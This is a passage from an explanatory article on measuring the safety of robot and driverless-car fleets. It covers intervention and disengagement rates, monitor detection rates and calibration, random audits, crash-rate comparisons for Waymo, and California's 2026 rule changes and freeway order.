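If people step in during 12% of episodes and α is 5%, the robots must be failing in at least 7.4% of episodes. If people step in during only 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no minimum failure rate, because every flag could be a false alarm. The intervention rate can therefore show that robots fail often, but not that they fail rarely. Even at 12%, the formula gives no minimum for missed failures, because the monitor may have caught every failure.

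An upper limit on missed failures requires a detection rate that engineers have shown to be at least some value β. Real flags can't outnumber interventions, so p × d is at most I. For every real flag there are on average (1 − d) / d missed failures, which is at most (1 − β) / β. Together these give

missed failures ≤ I × (1 − β) / β.

| Proven detection rate (β) | Most episodes that could be missed failures, if I = 3% |
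|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.33% |
| 95% | 0.16% |
| 99% | 0.03% |

For a fixed β, the limit falls in proportion to I, so a low intervention rate is evidence of few missed failures. Without a value for β, fleet B's operators cannot distinguish their fleet from fleet A.

The formula must count all flags, including those that never reach a person. If automatic recovery handles 60% of flags, an intervention rate of 3% means a flag rate of 7.5%, and the limit at β = 90% rises from 0.33% to 0.83%.

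Missed failures are also only part of what remains. If people rescue 70% of failing episodes and ruin 5% of good ones, as in the earlier handoff example, about 0.7% of fleet A's episodes still fail. In most of those, the monitor raised a flag but the person couldn't fix the problem.

### Calibrating on failures

To get a value for β, engineers have to calibrate on failures instead of successes, which is what Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) do in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their method works as follows:

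1. Collect examples of unsafe situations, such as failed grasps, and give each one a safety score. A higher score means that the situation looks safer.
2. Score each new situation in the same way and compare it with the past failures.
3. Raise an alert unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them.

The ranking argument for successful episodes also applies to failures. Given 30 past failures, a new failure of the same kind has a 1/31 (3.2%) chance of looking safer than all of them. A rule that flags every episode except those that look safer than all 30 therefore detects more than 95% of failures on average.

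Luo and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts whether a gripper will manage to pick up and move an object. When they aimed to miss at most 5% of failures, the system missed 5% and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. When they allowed 10%, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%. When they replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the guarantee still held, but only because the system raised false alarms on at least 90% of successful grasps.

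A high β can therefore lead to many interventions. With d = 95% and f = 11%, a fleet that fails in 2% of episodes would have an intervention rate of nearly 13%, over four times fleet B's, but would miss only one twenty-fifth as many failures. Ranking the two by intervention rate would wrongly make fleet B look safer.

A warning system can raise fewer false alarms if it learns from successful episodes as well as failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system that learns from 25 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones. Adding the safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee on missed failures. The lowest miss rate that such a system can guarantee is 1 / (N + 1), where N is the number of failures used for calibration. The quadcopter system uses all 25 failures both to learn and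 to calibrate, so its minimum is 3.8%. A conventional classifier in the same test had to set aside 10 of the 25 for calibration, which raised its minimum to 9.1%.

As with false alarms, the guarantee holds only on average. Under the 30-failure rule above, about one in five sets of 30 failures would give a monitor with a true miss rate above 5%, and about one in 24 would give a rate above 10%. Thirty failures are therefore good evidence for β = 90% but weak evidence for β = 95%.

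The choice of failures matters as much as their number. In a fleet where people answer every flag, the easiest failures to collect are the ones the monitor has already flagged, and a monitor calibrated on those will seem to catch every failure. Engineers need to find failures without the monitor's help, for instance by running test episodes in which nobody acts on flags. For fleet A, collecting 30 failures this way would take about 1,500 episodes. Provoking failures is quicker, but the monitor may respond differently to staged failures than to natural ones.

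### When robots fail in new ways

Because the method uses only failures, β doesn't depend on how often the robot fails. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe examples from their driving data, which made unsafe ones more common. The miss rate stayed within its limit. If a worn gripper makes a robot drop twice as many cups, β holds as long as the drops still look the same to the monitor.

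β no longer holds if the robot starts failing in new ways. Suppose fleet A begins handling a new product, and a fifth of its failures are now of a kind that the monitor flags only 10% of the time. The overall detection rate drops from 95% to 78%. Missed failures rise from 0.1% to 0.44% of episodes, but the intervention rate falls from 3% to 2.7%. A manager who watched only the intervention rate would think that the fleet had improved.

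Training on human corrections can have a similar effect, because the corrections come mostly from failures that the monitor flagged. Suppose training removes 80% of the failures that fleet A's monitor can detect and none of the ones it can't. The fleet has improved, and its intervention rate falls by half, to 1.5%. But all the missed failures remain, so the monitor now detects only 79% of failures, down from 95%. An engineer who kept using β = 95% would calculate that at most 0.08% of episodes are missed failures, when the true figure is still 0.1%. The error would grow with every round of training.

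Luo and colleagues leave changing conditions to future work, but point out that recalibrating takes fairly little data, since most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. But someone first has to notice that conditions have changed, and a new kind of failure that the monitor can't detect won't raise any flags.

They also warn that the guarantee is more reassuring to a single driver than to a company with a large fleet. It limits the chance of missing each failure, but a company might still miss many failures on the same day. This hardly affects most drivers, who will never have more than one collision. In 100 random splits of their driving data, miss rates stayed close to the target. That test is only partly reassuring, because shuffling the data spreads unusual conditions across all the splits, while many vehicles in a real fleet can meet the same unusual condition at the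 same time.

### Missed failures and harm

Even an exact count of missed failures wouldn't measure safety. A robot that fails to pick up a sponge hurts nobody. But if a robot carries a knife close to somebody's hand and then puts it in the drawer, the episode counts as a success, and a monitor trained to detect failed tasks has no basis for flagging it.

The difference can reverse the ranking of the two fleets. Suppose fleet A handles glass and one in ten of its missed failures breaks something, while fleet B handles cushions and only one in 1,000 does. Over 100,000 episodes, fleet A has ten harmful missed failures and fleet B has two or three. If one in 5,000 successful episodes also does some harm, each fleet has another 19 or 20 harmful episodes, which is more than its missed failures cause.

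Interventions vary just as much in what they prevent. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, sorted the interventions they recorded while testing a self-driving van on public roads in Germany. Over 26 rides and 236 km, people took control 30 times, or about once every 8 km. The researchers then used the van's logs to put each case into one of five categories:

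- a critical failure, where a crash or similar danger was imminent
- a precaution, where the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- a traffic violation with no immediate danger
- a deadlock, where the van had stopped safely but couldn't continue
- a false positive, where the van was driving safely and legally

In two of the 30 cases, the software lost its connection to the van in the middle of a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In five others, the van had stopped safely and a remote operator got it moving again. Six interventions were unnecessary, which Seegert and colleagues attribute to the safety driver's lack of trust in the system. The rate of one intervention per 8 km counts all of these equally.

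This kind of sorting takes detailed logs and an expert's judgement about what would have happened next. It also covers only the occasions when somebody intervened, so the 30 don't include anything dangerous the van did that the safety driver didn't notice.

### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of interventions comes from California, where companies testing automated cars had to report each year how often the cars left autonomous mode. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching that mode off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies also had to report their mileage and who or what started each disengagement, and describe the circumstances in plain language.

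Journalists and companies soon used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) notes that Waymo's figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* gives later rates of 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise, which correspond to about 110 and 68 disengagements. With so few events, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance, even if the companies had driven on identical roads.

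Other gaps were far too large to be chance but hard to interpret. Seegert and colleagues cite published rates that range from one disengagement in 5,000 miles to three per mile. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, describes earlier research on the reports from 2014 to 2018. Companies had recorded 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles, or one every 23 miles. About 147,000 of them came from two companies, so the statewide average mostly reflected those two. Both had described every human takeover only as "operator takeover".

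Khan and colleagues analysed the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, in some cases only out of caution. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened. The state hadn't given companies a list of causes to choose from, so the amount of detail varied widely.

The test driver acted as the monitor, and nobody knew the driver's detection rate or false-alarm rate. According to Robohub, companies trained drivers to take over whenever they felt uncomfortable. That policy is sensible on a public road, but a company with more cautious drivers would report more disengagements with the same software.

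California dropped disengagement reports in new rules that it approved in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old definition covered only takeovers needed for safety, so either companies reported more than the rule required or the rule was too vague to apply consistently.

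The replacement is a monthly report of system failures. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the automated system from driving reliably. For each failure, the company must give the time, the exact location and a cause from a set list. Companies must also report their test mileage every month, along with the immobilised vehicles and hard braking described earlier. They must include every system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, so a company can't use its own simulator to decide which failures to leave out.

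The new measure should exclude most takeovers by nervous drivers, but it may also exclude some prediction errors. These errors, which include misjudging what another road user was about to do, were the most common type of cause in the reports that Khan and colleagues could classify, at 24%. If software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft from January, also covers situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so a regulator could argue that the misjudgment counts. Companies had asked for the narrower measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine takeovers.

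The same draft includes the text of an alternative that the DMV considered and abandoned. It would have kept disengagement reports but sorted them by reason, with separate categories for anomalous behaviour, the test driver's judgement and leaving the conditions the car was designed for. This would have been closer to what Seegert and colleagues did, and would have kept the cautious takeovers visible but separate from the serious ones.

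Regulators no longer depend on a single number. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires a company seeking a permit for commercial service to submit crash and hard-braking reports from the previous year. The company must also submit a record of system failures for cars that need a person ready to take over, or a record of immobilisations for more automated cars. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transportation authority, proposes five stages from testing to full commercial service. It would still use disengagements, alongside collisions, unplanned stops, vehicle retrievals and obstruction of emergency workers, to decide when a company can move up.

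### Seven companies and no figures

The old California reports mostly described cars with a test driver on board. For cars with nobody inside, the closest equivalent is how often remote staff step in, a figure that all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey in 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. It is most concerned about Tesla, whose remote staff can drive the car as well as advise it. In March, the office announced plans for a law with reporting requirements, and the senator asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

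The refusal isn't evidence that the rates are high. May Mobility objects that companies don't count interventions in a standard way, which is a fair description of what went wrong in California. But that is a better reason to adopt a standard definition than to withhold the rates, and a company could publish its own definition along with its figure.

The intervention rate would help show how much human work the cars need, which is close to what Markey's office wants to know. It wouldn't show how safe they are, because a car that requests help in every uncertain situation may be safer than one that seldom does. The request about the Austin school bus, which was answered wrongly, would count the same as a request that prevented a crash. If another car had driven past the bus without requesting help, it would have added nothing to the count.

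No company has published a minimum for the share of dangerous situations in which its cars request help. Without that figure, even a complete set of intervention rates would put no upper limit on how often cars fail to request help when they should.

### Lowering the rate without making robots safer

When investors, regulators or customers judge a company by its intervention rate, the company has a reason to lower that rate, and the easiest ways to do so don't involve improving its robots.

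Engineers can lower the intervention rate by raising the monitor's threshold. Suppose fleet A's engineers do this, and the detection rate falls from 95% to 70% while the false-alarm rate falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. The intervention rate drops from 3% to 1.7%, and missed failures rise from 0.1% to 0.6% of episodes. A limit on false alarms would not prevent this, because a higher threshold produces fewer of them. Turning the monitor off would also meet the limit, and would bring the intervention rate to zero. A required minimum detection rate would rule out both changes.

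People can raise their own thresholds for intervening too. HackerNoon's *Why Miles per Disengagement Misses the Point* gives an insider's account of this at Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck developer. Managers displayed miles per disengagement on a large status board and told staff that investors cared about it. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver thought he would help the company by taking over only when the truck was threatening other traffic.

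A company that tells its test drivers to take over sooner will probably make its tests safer but raise its published intervention rate.

A company can also lower its intervention rate by choosing easier work. Starsky's trucks could cover more than 1,100 miles between Houston and Phoenix on one long motorway, which is much simpler than driving the same distance in New York. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that California's reports were causing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places. Vogt had an interest in saying this because Cruise tested in the middle of San Francisco, but companies do have that incentive.

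The last way to lower the rate is to change what counts as an intervention. Suppose a fleet's cars send 1,000 requests for help a day and resolve 800 of them before anyone answers. The company could report all 1,000 requests, the 200 that someone answered, or only the answers that changed what the car did, which might number 20. Each count is reasonable, but a company that switches to a narrower one can cut its published rate by 80% or more without changing its cars.

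### What the rate is good for

The intervention rate directly measures labour. With the fleet size, pace and handling time of the earlier 100-robot example, fleets A and B would each keep three operators busy on average, even though one fleet's monitor is much worse than the other's.

The rate can also show whether a robot is improving, provided that the monitor, the work and the kinds of failure stay the same. Then d and f are constant, and any change in I comes from a change in p:

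change in p = change in I / (d − f).

If fleet A's intervention rate falls from 3% to 2% under those conditions, its failure prevalence has fallen from 2% to about 0.9%, and its missed failures have also more than halved. Interventions fall proportionally less than failures because the false alarms remain. Engineers who don't know d and f can still tell whether failure prevalence rose or fell, as long as the monitor is more likely to flag a failure than a success.

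Even HackerNoon's critical account suggests comparing software versions on runs under similar conditions and investigating the cause of each disengagement instead of only counting them. Because disengagements come before accidents, engineers can learn from them without waiting for someone to get hurt.

A sudden rise in the intervention rate is informative even when the cause is unclear. If a fleet with a 5% limit on false alarms goes from 3% interventions to 12% and stays there, either the robots are now failing in at least 7.4% of episodes or conditions have changed so much that the limit no longer holds. Both are good reasons to investigate before letting the fleet carry on.

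## What fleet data would support a safety claim?

An intervention rate leaves out failures that nobody noticed. A company that wants to claim it has few of these must look for them, which it can do by checking how a sample of the episodes that the monitor didn't flag ended. If it checks n independent unflagged episodes and finds no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of its unflagged episodes fail.

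The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes, which is (1 − x)ⁿ if each episode fails with probability x. That chance drops to 5% when x is about 3/n, so a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Finding no failures in 300 audited episodes therefore supports a rate below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. An audit that finds a few failures still puts an upper limit on the rate, but a higher one.

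| Failures found | Upper limit after 300 audits | Upper limit after 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The company has to set the number of audits in advance. If it keeps auditing until the result looks good enough, the limits no longer hold with 95% confidence.

Even 300 audits would identify the worse of the two fleets with the same 3% intervention rate, because its chance of a clean result would be less than 1 in 1,000. At two minutes each, 3,000 audits take 100 hours.

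### Choosing and checking the episodes

The company has to choose the audited episodes at random. Checking only those that came closest to raising a flag finds failures quickly, but a clean result would then be no evidence about failures in which the monitor's score stayed low, which are the most important ones to find. Checking only the day shift, or only episodes with clear video, causes similar problems. It is also best to draw the sample after the episodes have ended, since staff may take extra care with a robot they know someone will audit.

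Outcome checks must not rely on the monitor. If a robot cracks the underside of a cup while packing it and the monitor's camera images don't show the crack, an audit that uses the same images will miss it too. Somebody has to open the box and inspect the cup.

Auditors miss failures too. If they notice only 80% of them, 300 clean audits support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.25% instead of 1%. A company can measure how many failures auditors notice by slipping known failures into the sample and counting how many they catch. Auditors can also record harm in episodes that count as successes.

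### Why 10,000 episodes can count as 1,700

The 3/n rule assumes that episodes are independent, but a robot with a worn gripper will tend to fail again and again. Statisticians measure this with the within-robot correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one episode's outcome is no guide to another's on the same robot and 1 if a robot's episodes all end the same way. If each robot runs m episodes, the total number of episodes is worth only

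total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 100 robots, 100 episodes each and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 10,000 episodes carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. If none of them fails, the limit is roughly 0.18% instead of 0.03%. (The formula was built for averages, so its use here is approximate.)

| Robots | Episodes per robot | Total episodes | Equivalent independent episodes | Upper limit if none fails |
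|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,700 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,900 | 0.04% |

Running the same 100 robots ten times as long adds little evidence, because each robot counts for at most 1/ρ, or 20, independent episodes. Spreading the original 10,000 episodes over more robots adds far more.

A correlation of 0.05 is strong when failures are rare. If robots fail in 0.1% of episodes on average, a robot that has failed once has about a 5% chance of failing in any other episode. Engineers should estimate the correlation ρ from their own fleet, which is hard until some robots have failed.

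Adding robots doesn't help against a software fault they all share. If sharing a policy gives every pair of episodes a correlation of just 0.001, the fleet's data can never count for more than 1,000 independent episodes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 occasions on which driverless Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. For statistical purposes, these are probably closer to three independent events than 13, because they fell on only three days and all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the same defect.

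After a software update, the old episodes come from a policy that no longer runs. Suppose 3,000 clean audits are split evenly across six software versions. They support a failure rate below 0.1%, averaged over all six, but the current version has only its own 500 audits, which support a rate below 0.6%. Engineers can count the older audits toward the current version only if they have a reason to think the updates didn't make the robot worse.

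Changing conditions have a similar effect. If 60 of 3,000 clean audits took place at night, the upper limit on the failure rate for night work is 5%. The overall limit of 0.1% holds while night work stays at 2% of all work. If night work grows to 20%, the same audits can't rule out an overall failure rate of about 1%.

### What would have happened without help?

Audits can find missed failures in unflagged episodes because nobody intervened in them. When a person does step in, we can't observe how the episode would have ended without help. Suppose people step in during 3% of episodes, and a full check of the rest finds missed failures equal to 0.1% of all episodes. Without help, the robots could have failed in anywhere from 0.1% to 3.1% of episodes, depending on how many of the interventions prevented a failure.

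A company that claims its robots are safe with their human helpers can count how episodes end, including those where someone helped. But it needs the missing outcomes to claim that the robots would be safe with fewer helpers, or that its monitor catches a certain share of failures.

Engineers can estimate the missing outcomes with counterfactual simulation. They rebuild the scene from the robot's records, start the simulation at the moment the person took over, and let the robot's software continue. This is harder than restoring a saved simulator state, as the *RESCUE* experiments did, because the original scene was real. The simulator may model friction or cloth incorrectly, and engineers have to guess how people nearby would have reacted. The simulation also can't include anything the robot's sensors failed to record, such as a cyclist that a car never detected.

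Engineers can test a simulator on episodes that nobody interrupted, because they know how those episodes ended. But most of them are easy, and a simulator that predicts them well may still be wrong about the difficult moments that lead to interventions.

Simulation can also test how the software would have handled crashes between human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The result is encouraging, but Waymo developed both the software and the simulation used to test it.

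The other way is to leave some flags unanswered in low-stakes tasks, as engineers might after a policy update, but choose them at random, say one in ten. If failure follows 196 of 400 unanswered flags, about 49% of flags are correct, give or take five percentage points. Combined with an audit, this also gives the share of failures the monitor detects. If the monitor flags 9.25% of episodes and 49% of those flags are correct, detected failures make up about 4.5% of all episodes. If the audit shows that missed failures make up another 0.5%, the monitor detects about 90% of failures.

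The flags left unanswered have to be chosen at random, because staff who choose for themselves will ignore the ones that look harmless. Staff also need to be able to step in if an unanswered flag turns dangerous, and each time they do, no one learns what would have happened otherwise. Counting every such case as a failure gives a cautious estimate.

Results from low-stakes tasks may also not carry over to knives or traffic, where no responsible company would withhold help.

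### Rare and severe harm

Severe injuries are easier to notice than a cracked cup, but they are so rare that applying the 3/n rule to them takes an enormous amount of data. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the calculation for deaths involving driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

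Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and its cars add millions more every week. Reaching 275 million would not by itself establish a safety claim, because the test allows no deaths and its benchmark covers all American roads, whereas Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low.

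Robots that do short tasks collect episodes faster. The 100-robot fleet from earlier sections attempts 3,000 episodes an hour, so it would complete three million in about six weeks of continuous work. If nobody suffered a severe injury in that time, the data would support a claim that the rate is below one in a million episodes, before any allowance for correlation.

Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the driving needed to support a safety claim by counting earlier evidence, such as design reviews and simulator tests. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which is very hard to justify. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) lets an assessor state only, for example, 90% confidence that the fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. It then assumes the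 least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement.

Let R be the human rate, ε the lower rate in the statement and θ the assessor's confidence in it. In the worst case, there is a probability θ that the true rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is only just above R. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is at least

θ × e^(−εn) / [θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−Rn)].

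With θ = 90% and ε = R/10, this reaches 95% after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 50%, it takes about 300 million, slightly more than with no prior evidence. The reduction therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assessor's 90% is justified, and an assessor who works for the company has a reason to set it too high.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Ordinary crashes are common enough to compare a fleet's crash rate directly with human drivers', and counting them doesn't depend on a monitor or on anyone's decision to step in. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its benchmark is police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same places.

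Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently reached a similar result using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read every account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

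Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

These rates measure the whole system, including the cars' safe stops and remote staff. Unnecessary braking should lead to more rear-end collisions, but other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones. The confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference.

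About half of the driverless Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which makes injuries less likely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with human ones and found that a smaller share of the driverless crashes injured anyone. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

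Waymo's own figures are the most recent. Over 271 million miles, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). These figures combine all the software versions Waymo has used. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the total by version would weaken the statistics. But Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as saying that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

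Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data aren't enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Crash rates also leave out dangers that don't end in a collision, such as the school-bus and emergency-vehicle incidents described earlier (Streetsblog, *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026).

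### California's order on freeway driving

In November 2026, a regulator acted over this kind of danger. Waymo had begun offering passengers freeway trips in California a year earlier. After its cars entered construction zones in April and May, it suspended freeway driving and recalled the software. According to the recall report, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June, and Waymo gradually resumed passenger trips on freeways from late July.

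On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*), the DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people and machinery were working. It stressed that cars had done so again after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

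Waymo says none of the incidents involved a collision or an injury, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). It also paused freeway trips in its other cities without being ordered to, and is working with the DMV to resume them. It can also cite its overall record. In July, months before the order, the head of an association of state highway-safety offices argued for judging driverless cars on millions of miles of data. He warned against overreacting to a "single viral video" or an isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive.

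Waymo's low crash rate doesn't contradict the DMV's finding, because all the crash comparisons above exclude freeways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison. The low rate is good evidence about safety on city streets, but it provides almost no evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

Including freeways wouldn't have helped much. Suppose one in every 10,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles, or about 27,000 miles, had been in a freeway construction zone. Even with no crashes there, the 3/n rule would only exclude rates above about 110 crashes per million miles, which is 27 times the average Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers.

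The DMV's evidence also has a gap, because neither side has published how many construction zones Waymo's cars handled correctly or how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a rate. The strongest argument for the order is the narrower one that Waymo had declared the problem fixed and it came back. In conservative Bayesian inference, that is a reason to start with less confidence in the next fix.

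An intervention count probably wouldn't have shown the problem either, since a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help.

Waymo could support a claim about the next fix with a record of how its cars handle closures. To show that they wrongly enter fewer than 1% of freeway construction zones, it would need about 300 encounters without a mistake, all with the same software. Each would have to be at a different closure, because cars that meet the same row of cones on the same day are likely to make the same mistake. Test drivers could collect those encounters before driverless cars returned to the freeway, but whenever a driver took over early, Waymo would again have to estimate what the car would have done.
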